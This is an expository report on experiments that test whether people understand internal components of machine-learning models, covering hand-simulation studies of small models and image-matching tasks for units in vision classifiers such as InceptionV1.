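# Human-grounded evaluation of model interpretability: how experiments test whether people understand a model's internal components

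## What is tested when people are asked to understand a model

Human-grounded evaluation of interpretability tests by experiment whether people understand what goes on inside a machine-learning model. Experimenters show participants an explanation of an internal part of the model, such as a set of pictures or a sentence, and then give them a task they should be able to do only if the explanation has taught them something. Researchers often call a part of a model "interpretable" after inspecting it themselves. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluation in the field relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments with people as part of the remedy.

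Most of these models are neural networks. A programmer specifies a network's structure and training procedure, and training then sets the millions of numerical weights that determine what it does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its builders can inspect every weight and intermediate result. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand, so whether a component is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it.

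### A unit that responds to dog faces

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the same neuron runs at every position in the picture and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Averaging the grid gives one number per picture. A unit is either a single neuron or one of these averaged channels.

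Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that they believe responds to dog heads, whichever way the dog is facing. They looked at the photographs that activate the unit most and made a feature visualization, a synthetic image that a computer adjusts until the unit's activation is very high. The resulting image has impossible geometry, but everything in it is there because it raised the activation, so the image carries causal information that the photographs lack.

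A unit that seems to detect dog heads might respond only to a certain kind of fur, since either kind of unit would fire on nearly the same photographs. Olah and colleagues concede that researchers lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object.

The dog unit gets its activation from earlier units. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. To understand a circuit, a person has to know what each part responds to and how the parts affect one another.

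Many units cannot be described so simply. Another InceptionV1 unit is polysemantic. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They also traced how one kind of mixing arises. A unit in one layer detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, and the next layer spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

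They named this superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, and a third must overlap with them. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, a vast number of directions can coexist with very little overlap between any two. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, and the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

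If features are directions, an experimenter needs some way of finding them before showing them to anyone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Write $h$ for the list of activations that one input produces. The SAE computes feature activations $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and training minimises a loss with two parts:

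$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. For a photograph of a terrier beside a parked car, an ideal SAE would return a strong dog-head feature, a strong car feature and little else. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used a variant that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For most of the vision models they studied, their SAEs had 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active for any one image patch.

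The reconstruction is never perfect and can lose a lot of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction built from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Somebody who understood every one of those features would still be missing a good part of the information in the original activations.

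Papers use inconsistent terms for the parts of a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things that papers call "features", and some papers call an SAE's features "latents". "Component" is a convenient word for all of them.

### Three kinds of evaluation and three tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three kinds by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do real work. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. For the dog unit, one might give engineers a classifier that confuses breeds, explain the unit to half of them, and count the errors each half fixes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare the explanation's benefit with how much an explanation written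 by another person would have helped, which is a demanding baseline. Of the three kinds, application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence for the application being tested and costs the most.

Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified version of the real task. Lay participants can do the simplified task, so the experimenter can recruit many of them cheaply and control details such as the time allowed. This approach relies on the assumption that the simplified task preserves what was essential in the real one.

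Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. It uses a computed proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as a count of active features or the score of a program that takes the same test as people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, and the history of SAEs shows why. Researchers have optimised features for sparsity on the assumption that sparser features are easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this assumption fails if sparsity is optimised far enough, because a very large and very sparse dictionary would eventually assign one feature to each data point, which explains nothing despite scoring well on sparsity.

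Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded evaluation. One is binary forced choice, in which the participant sees two explanations and picks the better one. For the dog unit, the two explanations could be a feature visualization and a page of photographs. The task measures preference, so no answer is wrong. Its name is easily confused with the two-alternative forced choice used in later experiments, in which participants choose between two inputs, typically images, and one is correct.

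In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For a component, they predict its activation, such as whether a new photograph will activate a unit strongly. Doshi-Velez and Kim count an older test of topic models, which group words into themes, as forward simulation. In that test, participants see the top words of one theme mixed with a word that doesn't belong, and they can reliably find that word only if the theme makes sense to them.

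In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, and say what change to the input would change the output. For example, they might see a photograph that strongly activates the dog unit and say what alteration would stop the unit from activating. Someone who thinks the unit detects heads will suggest covering the head, while someone who thinks it detects fur may suggest covering the flank as well. The task can therefore distinguish between two beliefs that lead to the same forward predictions.

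### Decisions and components

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote about the output of a whole model, and many studies with people have also focused on that output. Participants see an input, such as a loan application or a sentence, with an explanation of the model's output. They then either predict the output or use it in a task. For example, Feng and Boyd-Graber compared explanations of a model while people answered trivia questions.

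Anyone who recognizes a beagle in a photograph can guess that a good classifier will answer "beagle", even without an explanation of the model. Everyday knowledge helps much less in predicting how strongly one channel in a middle layer will respond to that photograph. A person may also predict nearly all of a classifier's labels without knowing anything about its dog unit, or understand that unit well without knowing which breed the classifier will name. This report covers tests in which participants must understand an internal component, rather than only predict the model's final decision.

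### Why prediction stands in for understanding

Experimenters can't observe understanding directly, and asking people whether they have understood works badly. Colin and colleagues had participants describe SAE features in words and rate their own confidence. Of the six vision models in the study, the one whose features received the highest average confidence ratings was also the one whose features people were worst at locating in new images. Predictions about a new image are easier to mark, because the experimenter can run the model on the image and read off the activation. The image has to be new because participants could otherwise succeed by remembering the examples.

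Prediction also fits what many researchers say they want from understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as better control. Barez and colleagues turn the idea into a measure, the gain in accuracy that an explanation brings:

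$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If participants judge 80% of new images correctly with the explanation and 65% without it, the explanation raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 65% excludes what people could have guessed without the explanation.

Most experiments test something narrower than the definition. "Arbitrary inputs" would include shaved dogs, fur coats and drawings of wolves, but test images usually come from the same collection of photographs as the examples. Heads and fur usually appear together in those photographs, so someone who wrongly thinks a component detects fur will score as well as someone who correctly thinks it detects heads, or the reverse.

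A person can also predict when a component activates without knowing what the activation does. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a component from explanations of its downstream effects, and would prefer to have both. A network may also carry information that it never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require. If switching a component off changes the output, the component matters, but Hu and colleagues warn that the same change may be consistent with several accounts of what it does. If the classifier got worse at dogs without the dog unit, the unit might have been supporting the dog labels or suppressing the cat labels. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that certain units detect curves. Three of them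 concern weights, which sorting photographs does not test: how earlier units build the detector, how later units use it, and whether weights set by hand can reproduce it.

A patient person with the full list of weights could also calculate any activation exactly without understanding the model any better. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding, at least as people have known it so far, needs a compact description. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though three rules are enough never to lose. Experiments keep explanations short and withhold the weights, which prevents participants from simply calculating the activations.

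### Understanding and faithfulness

A person can understand an explanation that is not faithful, meaning that it is not true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction between descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, and relevancy, which is the insight it gives to a particular audience.

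An explanation can be clear, and even useful, without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly determined the model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more and do better at their own task, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. The stakes are higher when, for example, a judge mistakes such an explanation for the model's actual grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

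A complete list of a network's weights is as faithful as a description can be, but by Lillicrap and Kording's account nobody understands it. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions mean nothing to a human.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. This argument is sound against asking people to rate explanations, but weaker against forward simulation, where participants' predictions are checked against the model's actual activation. People who carefully follow a false explanation will eventually predict wrongly, provided the test includes inputs for which the false and true explanations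 lead to different predictions.

Forward simulation gives a single score that depends on both whether participants understood the explanation and whether the explanation is correct. If participants read that a unit detects dog heads and then predict its activations badly, they may have misread the label, or the label may be wrong. The experimenter can tell which only by already knowing how the component works, and this usually requires a model small enough to write out in full.

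## Working through a small model by hand

If a model is small enough to write out in full, an experimenter can give participants the whole computation and ask them to carry it out, which is the most literal form of forward simulation. The explanation is then the model itself, so it cannot be unfaithful, and a wrong answer must come from the participant. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calls a model human-simulatable if a person can step through its calculations in a reasonable amount of time. Participants report the output of the whole model, but the models are so small that they work through every internal part to get it.

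### Counting the steps

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a linear model that predicts the price of a New York apartment, in dollars, from two inputs:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the model predicts 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = 1,015,000 dollars. The calculation takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. A reader can also easily see how changing an input affects the prediction, since another bathroom always adds 350,000 dollars.

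A neural network with two inputs takes far more work. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a screen from its experiment that shows such a network. (The paper's text describes one layer of three units between the inputs and the output, but the screen shows two such layers.) The inputs, a = −85 and b = −17, feed into units f, g and h, which feed into units j, k and l, which feed into the output.

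| Unit | Weighted sum plus a constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| f | −2.42a + 0b + 0.84 = 206.54 | 206.54 |
| g | −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58 = 16.42 | 16.42 |
| h | 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31 = −112.91 | 0 |
| j | 0f + 0g + 0h − 0.83 = −0.83 | 0 |
| k | −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09 = −221.19 | 0 |
| l | −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73 = −85.06 | 0 |
| Output | 0j + 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 = −4.78 | "No" |

Each unit in the first layer takes five steps, which are two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with zero. Each unit in the second layer has three inputs and takes seven steps. The output takes six, so the total is 15 + 21 + 6 = 42 steps, not counting the final formula that turns the output into "yes" or "no" (a negative output means "no"). In general, a layer of $m$ units with $n$ inputs each takes $m(2n+1)$ steps.

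Slack and colleagues then asked what the network would output if a were −89 instead of −85. Participants could redo the whole calculation, using only arithmetic as in the first question, but someone who understood how the parts affect one another could answer quickly without doing so. The change raises f and g slightly and leaves h at zero. The weights from f and g to the next layer are all negative or zero, so j, k and l, which were already off, stay off and the output is still "no".

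### Trees, regressions and networks

Slack and colleagues put both questions to 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A logistic regression weights and adds its inputs, as the apartment model does, and converts the total into a yes or a no. The experimenters trained all three models on invented data with two, three or five inputs, so nobody could guess the answers from everyday knowledge.

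Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add, with one page for each layer of the network. For the changed input, they could see their earlier working but got no new blanks to fill in. Half the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the answer half the time. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried.

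| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the changed input, Slack and colleagues could not distinguish people's scores with the network from guessing. They call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, so the tree and the regression passed and the network failed. On the original input, though, people's scores with the network and the regression did not differ significantly.

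These scores are low for a task whose worksheet spelled out every step. If each participant either did the calculation perfectly or guessed, a score of 60% would mean that only one in five did the calculation, and the tree's 77% would mean that just over half did. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the regression and network tasks. The scores therefore partly reflect how well people cope with a long worksheet. The format may also have favoured the tree, which required comparisons but no arithmetic.

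Following a decision tree correctly doesn't show which of its questions mattered. A path may include a question whose two answers would have led to the same result. *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people find by inspecting interpretable models can be correct and still contain any number of redundant inputs.

To predict difficulty across different kinds of model, Slack and colleagues also wrote a program that counts the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on a given input. At each branch of a tree, it counts one operation to fetch a value, one to check whether the path has ended and one to choose a direction. In their example, an input that reaches its answer after five branches takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten branches takes 32. The difficulty of a tree can therefore vary with the input.

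People took longer as the number of operations rose, on both the original input and the changed one. On the changed input, this pattern was clearest for trees. Some people spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy was less closely related to the number of operations than the paper's abstract suggests. It clearly fell for trees as the number rose, but showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. Those two models covered narrow ranges of operations that did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. They tested only networks at that length, so the cause could be the number of operations or something particular to networks.

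### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how much people saw of a model that predicted apartment prices. The model used either two or eight properties of an apartment, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

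In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each new apartment they then saw, they guessed what the model would predict, learned its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The participants who saw no weights serve as a baseline for how much people can learn from the examples alone.

Showing people the complete model helped when it had two inputs, and this group predicted the model best. With eight inputs, seeing all the weights apparently hurt, since this group did worst, behind people who had seen no weights. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave the same result. Eight multiplications and eight additions or subtractions are well within an adult's ability, but participants answered on a slider and probably estimated more than they calculated.

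In a pilot for a later experiment, participants made a first guess about each new apartment before seeing the model's prediction. When participants had seen the two weights, their first guesses were also closer to the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights from earlier examples.

Being able to predict the model did not help people notice its mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the experimenters invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model predicts a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than participants who could not.

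There was no such difference in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before learning that there was a model. In the fourth, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. A red message pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses about the model may also have pulled their own estimates upwards, but that cannot explain the result of the fourth.

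The experimenters had seen from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the apartment accordingly. Visible weights can evidently help someone searching for a fault, even if they don't help someone pricing a dozen apartments for a small payment.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues used only one kind of model, the decision set, which is a list of independent rules, and varied its complexity. One rule in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), their longer account of the study, maps "rainy and grumpy or calm" to "dairy or vegetables". Participants read that a machine had learned the food preferences of aliens or, in a parallel version, which drugs would treat them. Because the subjects were aliens, participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The experimenters wrote the rules by hand so they could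 change one property at a time.

Participants chose a suitable food or drug, checked a recommendation, or decided whether replacing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation. The rule sets varied in length, in how often the relevant conditions recurred, and in the number of "cognitive chunks", intermediate concepts built from several conditions. The rules either defined a chunk by name or spelled out its conditions in full wherever they were needed.

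New concepts slowed people the most. Each one added about six seconds, compared with about one second for each additional line and about two for each additional item in a rule's conclusion. Across the range tested, new concepts added around 20 seconds, length around 10 and repetition at most a few. Giving a concept a name made people slower, by roughly 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that a definition on a separate line may force readers to look in two places.

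*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes an earlier round of the experiments, in which named concepts also slowed people down. In that round, however, additional lines caused the largest delays, so it is less certain than the 2019 results alone would suggest whether length or new concepts slow people more.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a rule set difficult could take longer over it. In pilot studies, time pressure made accuracy much worse. The experimenters also excluded recruits who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes over one question. This left 367 of the 900 recruits, so the results come from people who were already comfortable with logical rules.

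Lage and colleagues found that participants took longer and made more errors on questions about a changed fact than on plain simulation. They think participants probably had to simulate the rules first and then consider the change. In Slack and colleagues' study, participants answered the changed-input question much faster than the original one, but they had just worked through the model and still had their calculations in front of them.

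Since difficulty can show up as either errors or delay, a study that reports only one of them may miss it. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combine the two in an information transfer rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{I(\text{person's answers};\ \text{model's answers})}{\text{average response time}}$$

The numerator, called mutual information, measures in bits how much a person's answers reveal about the model's. If the two possible answers are equally common and errors are spread evenly between them, 77% agreement gives about 0.22 bits per question and 60% gives only about 0.03. By this measure, the gap between Slack and colleagues' trees and networks is much wider than it looks in percentages, and dividing by time widens it further because the networks took longer.

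### Computing the difficulty without participants

Experiments with people are difficult to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, and researchers often use a simple proxy instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of supposedly interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that people could simulate them. But the best proxy may depend on the task. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues used human results to guide their choice of model, and the results tended to favour different proxies on different datasets.

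Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, calculate a "cognitive complexity" score from the steps a learner would have to take in. They start from a theory of instruction according to which people can hold only a few items in working memory, but can treat anything they have already learned as a single item. For an algorithm $a$ and a group of users $u$, they draw a graph of operations that the group already knows and compute

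$$CC(a,u) = \sum_{n} e^{\,C(n)+P(n)+1}$$

Here $C(n)$ is the number of conditions to keep in mind during operation $n$, and $P(n)$ is the number of operations that feed directly into it. For example, to find the total revenue from a list of prices and quantities, most people would multiply each price by its quantity and then add up the products, which scores $e + e^2$, or about 10.1. Someone who knows the dot product, which does both at once, needs one operation and scores $e$, or about 2.7. If only items above ten dollars count, the extra condition raises the scores to about 27.5 and 7.4.

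Lalor and Guo's score concerns how hard a procedure is to learn rather than how long it takes to carry out, so adding a thousand items to the list would leave the score unchanged but add thousands of steps to an operation count like Slack and colleagues'. The score may also help explain why naming a concept did not help Lage and colleagues' participants. A name reduces the load only for people who already know what it stands for, and these participants were meeting each concept for the first time.

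Lalor and Guo calculate the score without user studies, which keeps costs low but leaves its central assumption untested. They chose an exponential because difficulty grows faster than the number of interacting items, and they acknowledge that other curves are possible. They apply the score to two recommendation algorithms, one of which people commonly consider easier to interpret. Agreement with that opinion is weak support for a measure meant to replace intuition. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, such a proxy still needs an experiment comparing it with what people can do.

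### Why the test does not scale

Slack and colleagues planned to include data with ten inputs but dropped it after a pilot showed that people took too long. Image classifiers are many orders of magnitude larger. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that a heavily compressed network has about 100,000 parameters, so working through a single picture would require at least 100,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, these would take more than eleven days without a break.

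Errors would also accumulate. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 96% chance of completing the apartment calculation without an error. The chance falls to 66% for the 42-step network and to 37% for 100 steps. Some errors would not change a yes-or-no answer, but completing 100,000 steps without one is practically impossible. A calculator would prevent these errors, but it would also do the work that the test was supposed to measure.

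Even a single unit deep inside an image classifier takes too much arithmetic to work through by hand, because its response depends on all the layers before it. Later experiments therefore leave the calculation to the computer and ask participants only to predict how one component will respond to a new input. This method can test whether people understand parts of very large models, but not whether they understand how the parts work together, which is a task for studies of circuits.

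## Guessing which image activates a unit

A person can show some understanding of a unit by looking at pictures that activate it strongly and then picking out another picture that does the same. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this into a controlled experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. As far as they knew, earlier experiments with people had tested only explanations of a model's final decision. They used InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the classifier with the dog-head unit.

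### One trial

Before the experiment, Borowski and colleagues run 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and record the unit's activation for each one. Every unit in the study is an averaged channel. They read the activation before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. They then rank the photographs by activation and use only those at the two ends.

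The reference images, which serve as the explanation, are nine photographs from the top of the ranking and nine from the bottom. The participant judges two query images, one more photograph from each end. To avoid depending on a few particular photographs, the experimenters sort the candidates at each end into ten groups by rank and give each participant one random photograph from each group. The strongly activating query image should have come from the highest group, but because of a programming error it came from ranks 91 to 110, still within the top 0.3% of the collection.

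In the other main condition, computer-generated feature visualizations replace all 18 reference photographs. Nine are optimised to raise the unit's activation as far as possible and nine to lower it. The query images are still photographs.

The participant sees the nine weakly activating references on the left, the nine strongly activating ones on the right, and the two query images in the middle. For the dog-head unit, the right side might show dogs of nine breeds, the left side nine buildings, and the middle a poodle and a bridge. The participant decides which query image belongs with the images on the right and clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside it to show how confident they are. A frame then marks the correct image. There is no time limit. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants only that a computer program had "favorite images" and asked them to find another one.

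An answer is correct if the chosen image has the higher activation. The score is the proportion of correct answers, and the experimenters analyse confidence and response time separately. As with Slack and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, guessing gives 50%, so a score overstates what people know. If participants know the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guess in the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

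An accuracy of 80% would mean that participants knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed between the two images otherwise. Even when they knew the answer, they may not have known what the unit detects, since a few reported ruling out the weakly activating image and choosing the other one.

### Photographs against feature visualizations

In Experiment I, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. Each person did the task with photographs as references, with feature visualizations, and with no references. In Experiment II, 23 people (10 experts and 13 lay people) judged units from a set of 80, 20 of which were also in Experiment I. The experimenters varied how many references they showed and whether these included weakly activating ones.

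| Experiment | References shown | Photographs | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| II | Nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| II | One strong | 73% | 65% |

Without references, participants scored close to chance, so nearly all of the accuracy above 50% came from the explanation. By Barez and colleagues' measure, photographs added roughly 40 percentage points and feature visualizations roughly 30. Participants' correct answers were also more confident with photographs, and 3.7 seconds faster on average.

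Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to outperform feature visualizations. The visualizations should have had an advantage because they carry causal information, and they also activate the unit about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. When the experimenters stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the visualizations lost most of their contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

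One could object that the contest was unfair because it is easier to match a photograph with other photographs than with a synthetic image. Borowski and colleagues answer that natural inputs are the right test because people mainly want to know how units behave on them. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose, but it doesn't establish that people learn more from photographs about what drives the unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs will probably show whole birds, and a viewer cannot tell whether feathers, beaks or blue sky matter. As with dog heads and fur, a participant who wrongly settles on beaks can still choose the right image. Photographs probably encourage more such mistakes than feature visualizations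 do, because of all their incidental content.

Results were also less stable for feature visualizations than for photographs. With 18 references in both experiments, accuracy with photographs hardly changed, but accuracy with feature visualizations fell from 82% to 72%, a larger drop than the four-point margin of error on each figure would suggest. The second experiment used mostly new units, from five layers instead of nine. It also included lay people, but they are unlikely to explain the drop, because Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and experts ($p = 0.44$). The 82% reported in the paper's abstract is the higher of the two estimates.

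The experts' lack of a clear advantage makes sense, because the task requires comparing pictures and no knowledge of networks. Zimmermann and colleagues later worded the question to reflect this. They asked which query image better matched the references on the right, so participants did not need to know that the pictures had anything to do with a network. A high score therefore shows that the pictures at one end of a unit's range share a visible property that people can recognize in another picture. It does not show that people can describe that property in words.

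Critics had also suspected that researchers publish only their best-looking feature visualizations. To test this, Borowski and colleagues hand-picked nine of the 45 units in Experiment I, most of them from a published gallery of interpretable units, and drew the other 36 at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for photographs ($p = 0.59$) or feature visualizations ($p = 0.18$) alone. It was significant when the two conditions were combined ($p = 0.035$), though Borowski and colleagues describe the effect as small. With ten participants and nine hand-picked units, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results make it unlikely that people can understand only the hand-picked units.

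Accuracy varied much more from unit to unit. All ten participants were right about some units, typically those whose images shared a clear object part or shape. For the hardest unit with feature visualizations, only four participants were right, but nine were right when they saw photographs instead. Another unit showed the reverse pattern. A score therefore describes a unit together with a particular explanation of it, so a low score with one kind of picture doesn't show that the unit itself is "uninterpretable". Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and could not tell how the participants had done it.

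### Nine models, from small to large

Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to test whether larger models have units that are easier to understand. This seemed plausible for two reasons. Models trained on more data make errors more like people's, so they may rely on features that people would recognise. A larger model also has more units, so it may have less need to store several features in one unit.

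The nine image models in the study differed in size, design and training. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50, a wider version of it, and DenseNet-201 were convolutional networks from generations between those two. Another model was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them together. Two more used the ResNet-50 and vision transformer designs but were trained by a method called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million labelled ones. The last was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool a classifier.

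The experimenters drew about 84 units from each model, or 767 in all. They first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. About 30 people recruited online judged each unit with each kind of reference image. The experimenters spread these judgments over several sets of images so that one unusually easy or confusing set could not determine a unit's score. They used only photographs as references for the two vision transformers, because there was no accepted method for making feature visualizations of their units.

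With photographs, people guessed correctly near 80% of the time for every model. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and people did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time. Colin and colleagues report scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer. The models' accuracy as classifiers ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to how well people predicted their units from photographs. With feature visualizations, people did worse on the units of the more accurate classifiers. Units were also no more predictable in models whose decisions resembled those of people.

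Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain from scale, but their study could have missed differences between models smaller than ten percentage points. They decided beforehand that a difference of that size would matter in practice, and chose the number of units so that they could detect it. Still, a gain would have meant higher scores for the newer models, and those scores were, if anything, lower. A later study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a program in place of participants to cover more than 70 million units from 835 models. It reports that better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

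Photographs again explained units better than feature visualizations in every model tested with both. The robust ResNet-50 was the most promising case for feature visualizations, because optimisation on such a model tends to produce cleaner images. People understood its feature visualizations significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped them far more. For almost all models, people who felt sure of an answer based on photographs were right more often than people who felt unsure. With feature visualizations, this was true for at most two models.

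Within a single model, some units were far easier to interpret than others, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not find out why. In most models, a unit's depth was only weakly related to how easy it was to interpret. In the two CLIP models, however, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones, which suggests that training on very large datasets may help the later layers at the expense of the early ones. The researchers also tested whether units were easier to interpret if they responded to one spot in a picture rather than diffusely, or if they were rarely active and so might respond to something more specific. Neither property predicted people's scores.

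### The released responses

Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) so that others could look for better predictors. It contains more than 130,000 responses, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, as well as the query images and explanations they saw. About 76,000 passed all the quality checks. *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the first public version, which had just over 120,000 responses and kept those that had failed a check in a separate file.

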